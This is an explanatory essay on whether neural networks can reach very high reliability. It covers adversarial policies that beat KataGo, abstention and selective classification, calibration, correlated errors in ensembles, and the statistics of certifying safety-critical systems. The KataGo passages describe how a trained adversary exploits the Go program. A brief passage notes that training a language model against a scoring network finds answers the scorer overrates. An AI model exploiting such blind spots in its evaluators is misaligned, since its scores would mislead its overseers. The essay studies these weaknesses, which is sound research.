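Go should be a better test of whether skill brings reliability, because a Go program trains against an opponent from the start. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the free points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised version of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also checks its network's suggestions by searching possible continuations before each move.

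In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It made only legal moves and KataGo received every position accurately, so no perturbation limit applies.

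The adversary's first strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and repeated the attack. The new adversary instead got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

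Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games against the ring strategy. When it searched 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 95.7% of games. With 10 million positions, it lost 72%. Search made KataGo more robust, but it required a very large amount of computation and did not remove the fault.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, although it beats a program that beats professionals. Its strategy also worked on other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. Measuring average playing strength in games between good players would not have revealed the fault.

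KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the earlier adversary further. That adversary then won 65% of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 that examined 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary found a new way to make KataGo give away two stones. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. After still more training, the first adversary used a larger, oblong ring to beat a network from May 2024, winning 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

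The defence made KataGo harder to beat, since the original ring strategy had won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The training may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo had not learned the general principle that a ring of stones needs free points like any other group. It handled more cases like those in its training data but still failed on other kinds, much as Neural GPUs learned to add with carries of 20 digits but not 30.

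Researchers have long disagreed about whether enough training would eventually remove such faults. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks to retain "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the intended rule, even with as much computing power as developers could realistically add. Paul Christiano guessed that getting every altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Mądry and colleagues' results with larger networks and Gaziv and colleagues' photographs support Christiano's view. The evidence from KataGo supports Yudkowsky's, but it covers only the amount of adversarial training that its developer had done by 2024.

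### When nobody is trying to cause errors

Nobody is trying to fool most digit-reading systems. People who address envelopes want the post office to read them correctly, so an error that only a deliberate search can find may never occur there. When a system's inputs don't depend on the network's answers, the average error rate on real inputs is the right measure, and adversarial training may even be harmful. It made Mądry and colleagues' network less accurate on unaltered digits, and in Mu and Gilmer's tests it made a network much less accurate on brightened and foggy ones.

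A search can find a network's errors even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the strength of metal brackets, and it greatly overrates one random design in 100,000, which makes it 99.999% reliable on random designs. The engineer then uses it to score a million random designs and keeps the one with the highest score. About ten of the million will be overrated, and the chance that none are is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the overrated designs score higher than any sound one, the engineer will almost certainly choose a bad bracket, so the network's error rate on designs chosen this way is close to 100%.

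The program selects for high scores, so it also selects errors that raise the score, without any intent to deceive. An and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they picked the best of many MNIST ensembles by test score, which favoured those with lucky guesses. The FAR AI essay makes the same point about training, where the "adversary" can be as simple as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step. When developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second network, the training will also find answers that the second network overrates.

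The amount of selection therefore matters more than whether anyone intends to cause errors. Redwood's filter took the first sentence that the classifier accepted, which is very mild selection, and the estimated failure rate was 0.003%. A system that wrote a million sentences and chose the one with the lowest injury score would in effect search for the classifier's blind spots, much as the paid writers did.

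## Declining to answer and combining several networks

A digit reader can decline to answer and leave a difficult image to a person, though it can't replace the digit as Redwood Research's filter replaced a doubtful sentence. Ivan Vendrov, replying to alyssavance on LessWrong in 2022, thought existing MNIST networks might reach six or seven nines of reliability by answering "I don't know" on "the confusing 0.2% of digits".

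Another commenter, Ash Gray, objected that getting a network to do this meaningfully was still cutting-edge research. Vendrov answered that an engineer could use known methods to calibrate the network's confidence and have it decline to answer whenever it wasn't at least 90% confident in any digit. Gray accepted that this would probably work for MNIST but expected more complicated tasks to need a lot of engineering.

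Abstention means declining to answer, and coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers. The system computes a confidence score for each input and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. An engineer runs the system on labelled examples to measure its coverage and its error rate on the inputs it answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off.

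### A machine that reads cheques

LeNet-5's developers used it in a machine that reads the amounts on bank cheques. The machine finds the places that might hold the amount in figures and cuts the writing there into pieces that might be characters. LeNet-5 scores each piece, and the machine picks the valid amount whose characters have the best total score.

The program decides whether to trust that reading by comparing its score with the scores of all other possible readings of the same cheque. The raw score alone would be useless because a long or faint amount lowers the score of every reading. If the best reading doesn't score far enough above the others, the program sends the cheque to a human operator.

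On 646 business cheques with printed amounts, the machine read 82% correctly, read 1% wrongly and declined the other 17%. Its coverage was therefore 83%, and 1.2% of its answers (1/83) were wrong. An earlier version also got 1% wrong but declined 31%. One per cent of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the true error rate could easily be half or twice the measured rate.

Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it read at least half of all cheques correctly and misread no more than 1%. Several US banks began using this one in 1996, and within two years it was reading millions of cheques a day. If it also got 1% wrong in use, it misread about 10,000 of every million cheques. Abstention saved the banks a great deal of typing, but the machine's reliability was far below six nines.

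*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. An engineer can cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, as the banks in effect required, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Vendrov's proposal fixes coverage at 99.8%.

How well a system abstains also depends on more than its accuracy. The developers of LeNet-5 compared several classifiers by how many MNIST test digits each had to decline to reach a 0.5% error rate. Two modified versions of an earlier network, LeNet-4, had to decline fewer digits than the original, although all three were equally accurate when they answered everything. The modified versions were evidently better at giving low scores to the digits they misread.

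### A threshold with a guarantee

An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same examples may pick one that looks good by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this. The engineer chooses a target error rate and a small allowed probability δ that the true error rate exceeds it. The program sorts m labelled examples by the network's confidence, then uses binary search to look for the lowest threshold that meets the target.

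At each threshold, the program counts the answered examples, n, and the errors among them, e. It then finds the error rate b at which a count of e or fewer would be very unlikely:

P(at most e errors in n answers, each wrong with probability b) = δ / k

Here k is the number of thresholds the search tries, about log₂ m. Dividing δ by k keeps the total chance of being misled below δ. If b is below the target, the program tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. With no errors, a single threshold and δ = 0.05, the equation reduces to the 3/n rule.

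Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a network that got 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. They used about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check the result, with δ = 0.001.

| Target error rate | Photographs answered | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
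| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The network's error rate fell by a factor of seven when it declined to classify about a fifth of the photographs. On ImageNet, the network answered for almost 60% of the photographs, and the procedure could guarantee that the right answer was among its five best guesses for 98% of those.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs. If a company changes its scanners, the guarantee no longer holds until someone labels new examples. It also covers only the average over the inputs the network answers, so the network could still misread one person's sevens every time.

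The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the procedure uses them only to rank inputs. A network can report 99% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, as long as its errors still come near the bottom of the ranking. If the ranking is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the network has to decline more inputs or may miss the target.

In the experiments, the score was the probability that the network gave to its best answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off and measuring how much the answer varied. This second score worked as well as the first on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, at 60% coverage, its error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the first.

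### Whether declining 0.2% is enough

A single network built by An and colleagues misclassifies about 32 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Vendrov's allowance of 0.2% lets it decline only 20. Even if all 20 were errors, 12 would remain, for an error rate of 0.12%. A vote of three such networks makes about 20 errors, so to eliminate every error, its 20 lowest confidence scores would have to fall on exactly those images.

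The 90% threshold would also have to be much higher unless the network gave almost every digit a confidence either below 90% or extremely close to 100%. If the network is well calibrated, its answers with 95% confidence are wrong one time in twenty. If one digit in 10,000 got a confidence of 95%, those digits alone would cause five errors per million, five times as many as six nines allow.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) took a convolutional network that misread 0.42% of the MNIST test digits and made it decline to answer when the gap between its two highest scores fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold increased refusals but reduced errors only marginally. Each of the network's weights had just two possible values, which may make its scores cruder than those of an ordinary network, so a better network could abstain more effectively.

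MNIST has too few digits to confirm six or seven nines. By the zero-failure rule, confirming six nines takes 3 million answered digits without an error, and confirming seven takes 30 million, if the engineer has already fixed the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure searches for the threshold on the same digits, so it would need about 63 million to confirm seven nines.

The labels would also have to be nearly perfect. In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, workers rejected 0.15% of the MNIST test labels, so 30 million digits labelled with the same care would have about 45,000 disputed labels.

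Vendrov could still be right that networks would make extremely few errors on digits like MNIST's if they declined more of them. But the reliability of the whole process also depends on what happens to the declined digits. If a network declines 0.2% of digits and people misread a tenth of those, the final error rate is at least 0.02%, or 200 times the limit for six nines. Passing an ambiguous digit to a person doesn't make it clearer, though the person may be able to ask the writer what it was.

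Abstaining is more useful in tasks where waiting can make the input clearer, which it never does for a digit on paper. Vendrov compared abstention to a driver who sees something puzzling ahead and slows down. Slowing down gives the driver more time and a closer look.

### Where confidence misleads

A network is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for ordinary networks whose average confidence differed from their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence was 94.9% and the accuracy 91.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, the figures were 75.1% and 68.0%. The MNIST network was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 99.5%.

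An engineer can often correct overconfidence by dividing the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. But a correction that works on average may not hold at the highest confidence levels, where a high-reliability system operates. To check whether answers with 99.9999% confidence are wrong only once in a million, someone would have to label several million of them.

Calibration on ordinary digits also doesn't carry over to images of other things. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from their training data. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the network's scores are linear within each one. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually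 enters one region and stays there.

From then on, the gap between the two best scores grows in proportion to the multiplier. Suppose that, for a network choosing between two digits, the gap is 0.5 times the multiplier α. Its confidence is then

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α))

which is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing the scores by a constant only delays this, and abstention doesn't help because the confidence is high.

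The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixels can't be brighter than white, but the same construction worked in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until the MNIST network was 99.9% confident that the noise showed a digit, then capped the values that were too bright. On 98.7% of the resulting images, which were valid but meaningless, the network was still more than 95% confident.

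To reduce the problem, they trained a second network on both digits and noise. For each noise image, the training program searched for small changes that raised the network's confidence, then adjusted the weights so that the network would rate all ten digits equally likely. The table compares the two networks. "Accepted" is the share of images for which the network's confidence is above a threshold, set so that it answers 95% of real digits.

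| Images | Average confidence, ordinary | Accepted, ordinary | Average confidence, noise-trained | Accepted, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | 99.1% | 95% | 98.6% | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 31.3% |
| Clothes | 65.4% | 12.1% | 23.9% | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 46.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100% | 16.2% | 4.2% |
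| Digits altered to cause errors | 99.9% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 78.2% |

With ordinary training, the network declined to answer when shown random noise and most pictures of clothes, but it answered for almost every deliberately altered image and more than a third of the letters. Some of the errors on letters are unavoidable, because a handwritten O can look exactly like a 0. Training on noise helped most with images that look nothing like digits and least with letters. Hein and colleagues report almost no difference in test error, but it rose from 0.51% to 0.66%, or 15 more misread digits in 10,000.

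Ash Gray asked on LessWrong whether anyone trained networks on noise and abstract shapes labelled as garbage. In the 1990s, the cheque reader's version of LeNet-5 already had a similar class for rubbish, which its developers trained on the fragments left when the program cut the writing in the wrong places. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that a specially designed extra class prevents a network from becoming arbitrarily confident far from the training data. That solves the problem in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but the guarantee doesn't cover letters and altered digits, which lie close to the training data.

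Images of real digits can cause the same trouble. Spratling's networks were free to decline but still made many wrong decisions on corrupted digits.

### Newer ways to abstain

Most later work improves the confidence score or the guarantee. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network to classify and abstain together, instead of adding a threshold after training, and reported a consistently better trade-off between errors and coverage. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general method for controlling error rates that includes abstention as a special case. It uses the same kind of exact calculation as the 2017 procedure and also requires labelled examples.

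Tran and Aygun (2026), in *WisdomNet*, make the much stronger claim that a network can avoid all errors by declining doubtful inputs. They add one output unit to a trained network to signal that the answer may be wrong, then train the enlarged network only on the examples that the original misclassified. On several two-class datasets, they report an error rate of 0%, with the network declining about 10% of inputs or fewer.

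No finite test can establish error-free classification, as the 3/n rule shows. The extra unit may also have little to learn from. LeNet-5 misread only 0.35% of its training images, about 210 digits, and the unit's training would not cover any cause of error absent from those 210. Tran and Aygun hope that the unit will also pick out inputs that the original network got right by luck. That would be useful, but the method cannot guarantee it.

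### Voting when errors are shared

A vote among several networks can correct an error without declining the input. Suppose three networks each misread a share p of images, and their errors are independent. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of them err, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.003, about the error rate of An and colleagues' single networks, this is 0.0027%, or one image in 37,000. The trios they tested averaged an error rate of 0.2%, about 70 times higher.

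The difference arises because the networks tend to misread the same images. For two networks with the same error rate p, the correlation r measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. It is the amount by which the probability of a joint failure exceeds p², divided by the largest possible excess, p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

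If two networks each err on 0.3% of images and their errors are independent, they fail together on 0.0009% of images. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises this to 0.004%, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.18%. The more reliable each network is, the more a small correlation matters. If each network errs once in a million images, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 10,000 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

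Errors can be correlated even if the networks don't influence one another, because some images are harder than others. Suppose that, out of 10,000 digits, every network misreads the same 15 and has a 10% chance of misreading each of 150 others. A single network then makes 30 errors on average, 15 from each group. A vote of three networks still gets the 15 hardest wrong and misreads about four of the others, for a total of about 19. The correlation between the errors of two such networks is 0.55.

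These invented numbers are close to An and colleagues' results, in which a vote of three cut about 32 errors to 20. In the example, more voters would soon remove the remaining four errors but never the other 15. Real digits don't divide so neatly into these two groups. An and colleagues' ensembles of nine still made about 19 errors, about one fewer than the ensembles of three.

Varying the design helped just as little. Trios of networks with the same filter size averaged 99.79% accuracy, and trios with three different sizes averaged 99.80%. The networks in a mixed trio still learned from the same 60,000 images by the same procedure.

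Combining systems that differ more radically works better. The four systems that Keysers compared were a neural network, a support vector machine (a classifier that learns a boundary between classes) and two programs that match each image against stored examples. A simple vote among them, with ties going to the neural network, would have made 35 errors, compared with 42 for the neural network alone. However, their errors were not independent. All four failed together on eight images in 10,000, whereas with independent errors they would have done so on about eight in ten billion.

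The same four systems misread 127 of the test images between them, and all four misread eight of those. A combined system that answered only when all four agreed would therefore decline at least 119 images, or 1.2%, and make at most eight errors. Its reliability would be just over three nines, with six times as many refusals as Vendrov suggested. Some of the eight images are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, so the error rate on legible digits would be lower.

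### Pairs of networks on MNIST

Safety engineers have long used duplicate components to catch faults. Doran and Reif tested how well this works for digit readers. They gave one network the same image 10,000 times, and its output never changed. Running a second copy of the same network therefore achieves very little. It can detect a hardware fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but not a misreading, because both copies misread the image in the same way.

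They therefore paired networks that differed in design or in the precision of their internal numbers. The pair gave an answer when both networks chose the same digit and declined otherwise. The table gives results for four pairs on the 10,000 test images. The column for independent errors shows how many images both networks would misread if their errors were unrelated, calculated from the product of their error rates.

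| Pair | Errors by each network | Both wrong if independent | Same wrong digit | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks, similar precision | 42 and 49 | 0.2 | 21 | 46 |
| Two convolutional networks, different precision | 42 and 39 | 0.2 | 24 | 30 |
| Convolutional and fully connected | 42 and 151 | 0.6 | 17 | 152 |
| Two fully connected networks | 160 and 151 | 2.4 | 112 | 73 |

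The pair with 42 and 39 errors agreed on a wrong digit for 24 images, more than a hundred times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Both networks were wrong on 27 images, including three where they chose different wrong digits, so the correlation between their errors was about 0.67. Declining 0.30% of the images lowered the pair's error rate to only 0.24%, compared with 0.39% for the better network alone.

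The pair with the fewest shared errors was a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The fully connected network was much less accurate, so most of the digits the pair declined to classify were ones the convolutional network had read correctly. Adding a weak but different network can catch more errors than adding a strong, similar one, though with lower coverage.

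Doran and Reif also added the scores of two convolutional networks and picked the digit with the highest total. This left 34 to 37 errors, compared with 39 to 49 for single networks. Two networks trained on separate halves of the training set made 43 errors when their scores were added, no better than the 42 made by one network of the same design trained on all the images. Splitting the data made the networks more varied but gave each one fewer examples to learn from.

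Large language models share faults too. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, found three that confused the order of two events. If each is wrong on 85% of such questions, a majority vote among the three is wrong on 94%, even if their errors are independent. Voting improves accuracy only when most of the models are usually right, and none of these was usually right on such questions. Newer models could also share faults if developers train them on much the same text.

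### Checks that fail for different reasons

Jacob Pfau, another commenter on alyssavance's post, suggested that people handle unusual cases well partly because they constantly check one sense against another. A machine can do the same if it has a second source of information. Most cheques give the amount in both figures and words, so if a 4 looks like a 9, the machine can check it against the word "four".

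Comparing a cheque's amount in figures with its amount in words requires a second reader, accurate enough that the machine doesn't decline most cheques. It also requires that nothing spoils both amounts at once, as a bad scan or a writer who got the amount wrong in both places could. The cheque reader built around LeNet-5 read only the figures, for simplicity and speed.

Having the same network reread an image takes fewer resources than combining several networks, but the readings are less independent. Doran and Reif took 11 images of an 8 that their network had misread and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network read each image correctly at some angle. Small rotations rarely changed its answer on digits it had read correctly, so a change of answer could be a useful reason to decline. But the researchers already knew that all 11 images showed an 8. Without that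 knowledge, a reading of "3" at one angle and "8" at another would indicate an error but not which answer was correct.

Arithmetic can catch errors with even less computation. Suppose a form carries a 20-digit number whose last digit makes the sum of all the digits a multiple of ten. If a network misreads exactly one digit, the sum changes by between 1 and 9, so a one-line program always detects the error. With an error rate of 0.1% per digit, about 2% of such numbers contain a misread digit. The program misses errors only when two or more digits are misread and the sum is still a multiple of ten. If errors are independent and all wrong digits are equally likely, that happens in about one number in 50,000. The program has to decline almost all of the 2%, and it works only because the issuer added the extra digit.

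Other rules don't rely on the person who filled in the form. The cheque reader considered only character sequences that made a valid amount, so it could never return an amount with two decimal points. It could still misread $40 as $90, because both are valid amounts.

In industrial control, a rule can be a limit on a physical quantity. Doran and Reif describe a network that estimates what a faulty sensor would have measured. The control program can keep that estimate within fixed bounds, or ignore it if it breaks a rule that engineers set in advance. They also describe a safety system that must switch a machine off within 10 microseconds. Engineers would like to add a network that predicts failures early. If the network misses a failure, the machine does not shut down early, but the ordinary switch-off still works.

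A checker of this kind needs a rule that doesn't depend on the network's answer, and a safe action to take when the answer breaks the rule. A digit reader that sees only an isolated digit has neither. Switching off is usually safe for a machine, but an aircraft in flight can't stop its engines.

Developers can also limit what a system can do. alyssavance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the language model was not allowed to write any text. Customers heard only sentences from a human-approved list, so the system could not generate an insult, though it could still misunderstand an order. This works when a short list of responses is enough for the task.

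Rules protect only against the failures they were written to prevent. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, for example, did not protect it from the ring strategy.

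## Testing and proving that failures are rare

Abstaining, voting and checking answers against rules all make dangerous failures rarer. Before a system that uses these methods can go into an aircraft or a car, someone has to decide how rare failures must be and find out whether the system meets that limit. Many industries set the limit with safety integrity levels, each of which specifies how often a safety function may fail.

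In aviation, the limit on a failure's probability depends on its consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, sorts failures by their effect in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's work. A catastrophic one kills at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The table compares the FAA's limits with those of ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, and IEC 61508, the general industrial standard. The figures for cars are approximate and come from Lohn.

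| Highest average failure rate | Aviation | Cars | General industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | Minor | | |
| One in 100,000 hours | Major | | Level 1 |
| One in 1 million hours | | Level A | Level 2 |
| One in 10 million hours | Hazardous | Levels B and C | Level 3 |
| One in 100 million hours | | Level D | Level 4 |
| One in 1 billion hours | Catastrophic | | |

IEC 61508 has a per-use scale for functions such as an emergency shutdown. Level 1 allows up to one failure in ten uses, and level 4 allows up to one in 10,000.

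The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit of one failure in a billion hours from a target for the whole aircraft of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen only a hundredth as often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that a system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many such systems, they consider the requirement reasonable.

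Carmakers choose a level based on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could control the result. Lohn's examples include an airbag that inflates for no reason at level D, failed brake lights at level B, and the loss of both rear lights at level A.

### Applying the rates to a classifier

If every error counts as a failure, the accuracy of 0.99999997 that Lohn calculated for a classifier processing ten images a second meets only the most lenient limit in the table. At that speed, this limit allows one error in 36 million images, and the limit for catastrophic failures allows one in 36 trillion. The typical MNIST ensemble built by An and colleagues misreads 0.2% of digits, so it would meet the most lenient limit only if it read no more than one digit every two hours.

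Lohn adds that these limits apply to functions of a whole system, and a function can be more reliable than its components. Under the automotive rules, engineers may build a level D function from two level B components if the two are sufficiently independent. They can also let a human intervene, or restrict a self-driving car to dry, sunny places. A classifier inside such a system may err far more often than once in 36 million images if something else catches the errors. But it is hard to make two networks independent, as Doran and Reif found on MNIST.

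Some standards also decline to assign software a probability of failure. Lohn quotes a US military standard that calls it "difficult at best" to determine the failure probability of a single software function, and an aviation standard that says the likelihood of a software error can't be quantified as it can for random hardware failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

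The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers use development assurance instead. They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The checks must be more rigorous when the possible consequences of a failure are worse. Manufacturers therefore don't have to show by testing that ordinary flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, and it would be unfair to require such a test only for neural networks.

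But development assurance relies on requirements that engineers can trace through the design, and a trained digit reader has no such requirements. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the training data take the place of requirements and describe the problem incompletely at best. A neural network therefore depends more on testing than ordinary software does.

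### A test of 342,000 years

By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

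Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet their requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years.

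Littlewood and Strigini explain that this pattern is general because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability by less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one such fault would hardly change the failure rate, but a system with thousands of them would still fail quite often.

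Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only about 1.3 years to reach their target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

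To show that a classifier handling ten images a second meets the limit for catastrophic failures, a tester would need to run it on about 108 trillion images without an error. Computers that together processed a million images a second could finish in three and a half years, but every image would also need a correct label. A person labelling two images a second would take 1.7 million years and make far too many mistakes for the labels to be useful. A program could draw artificial digits with known labels, but the test would then measure the error rate on artificial digits, which may differ from the rate on real ones.

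### Counting on independence

Voting among several programs could let a tester establish a very low failure rate without measuring it directly, if their failures are independent. For example, if three programs each fail on one input in a million, the tester could measure those rates and calculate that a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion.

Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and might conclude that the programs were independent. It would then calculate a rate of about three failures in 10 billion hours, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher. To rule out a rare joint failure, the team would have to test for as long as it would for a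 single, extremely reliable program.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims about their death rate with 95% confidence. The times are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

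| Claim | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | about 500 years |

For the last claim, Kalra and Paddock also require an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement of 20%. Even if the cars were that much safer, about 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles.

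A larger fleet would shorten the test. With 10,000 cars, a company could drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but it would have to release the cars before it had the results. More frequent harms are much easier to test for. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers do, and 100 cars could drive that far in two months.

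Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours. The aviation limit for each catastrophic failure is about 270 times stricter, so road tests just long enough to show whether a car is as safe as a human driver would provide almost no evidence about whether it meets an aviation standard.

### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the system beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show how much that matters with Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new observations. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

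t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure would give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it the same chance of running for a billion more, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Engineers also have other evidence, such as the care they took in the design. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach. Nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so it's more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had. The post still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on how confident people were to begin with.

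Zhao and colleagues propose a method that needs only a partial statement of earlier beliefs. Suppose a regulator requires an error rate of at most one in 1,000, and the engineers are 90% sure that their network errs at most once in 10,000 images. The method assumes the worst that fits this belief. If the engineers are right, the error rate is exactly one in 10,000. If they are wrong, it is just above one in 1,000, which is the hardest violation to detect. After n images without an error, the probability that the network meets the requirement is then

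0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after about 830 images. The 3/n rule, which uses no earlier evidence, requires 3,000. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 3,300, so a weak initial belief does not reduce the number of images needed under these cautious assumptions.

Earlier evidence can thus save some testing, but at the strictest levels it has to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer must already believe before testing that the chance is almost even. A developer's past successes can't justify such a strong belief. If ten earlier products all met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, which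 leaves an 8% chance that it won't.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers of conventional software can sometimes be fairly confident that a program has no faults, and that developers of neural networks should aim for the same, apart from irreducible error. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), although two of them also worked on the earlier paper. They think a perfect network for a real application is unlikely to exist because failures are too easy to find, and the record on MNIST supports this view.

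### When old evidence stops counting

Zhao and colleagues' calculation assumes a frozen system in an unchanging environment. A change to either one weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. With ordinary software, an engineer can at least compare the old and new code to see what changed. Retraining a network can change every weight, so adding pictures of crossed sevens to the training data could also affect how it reads fours.

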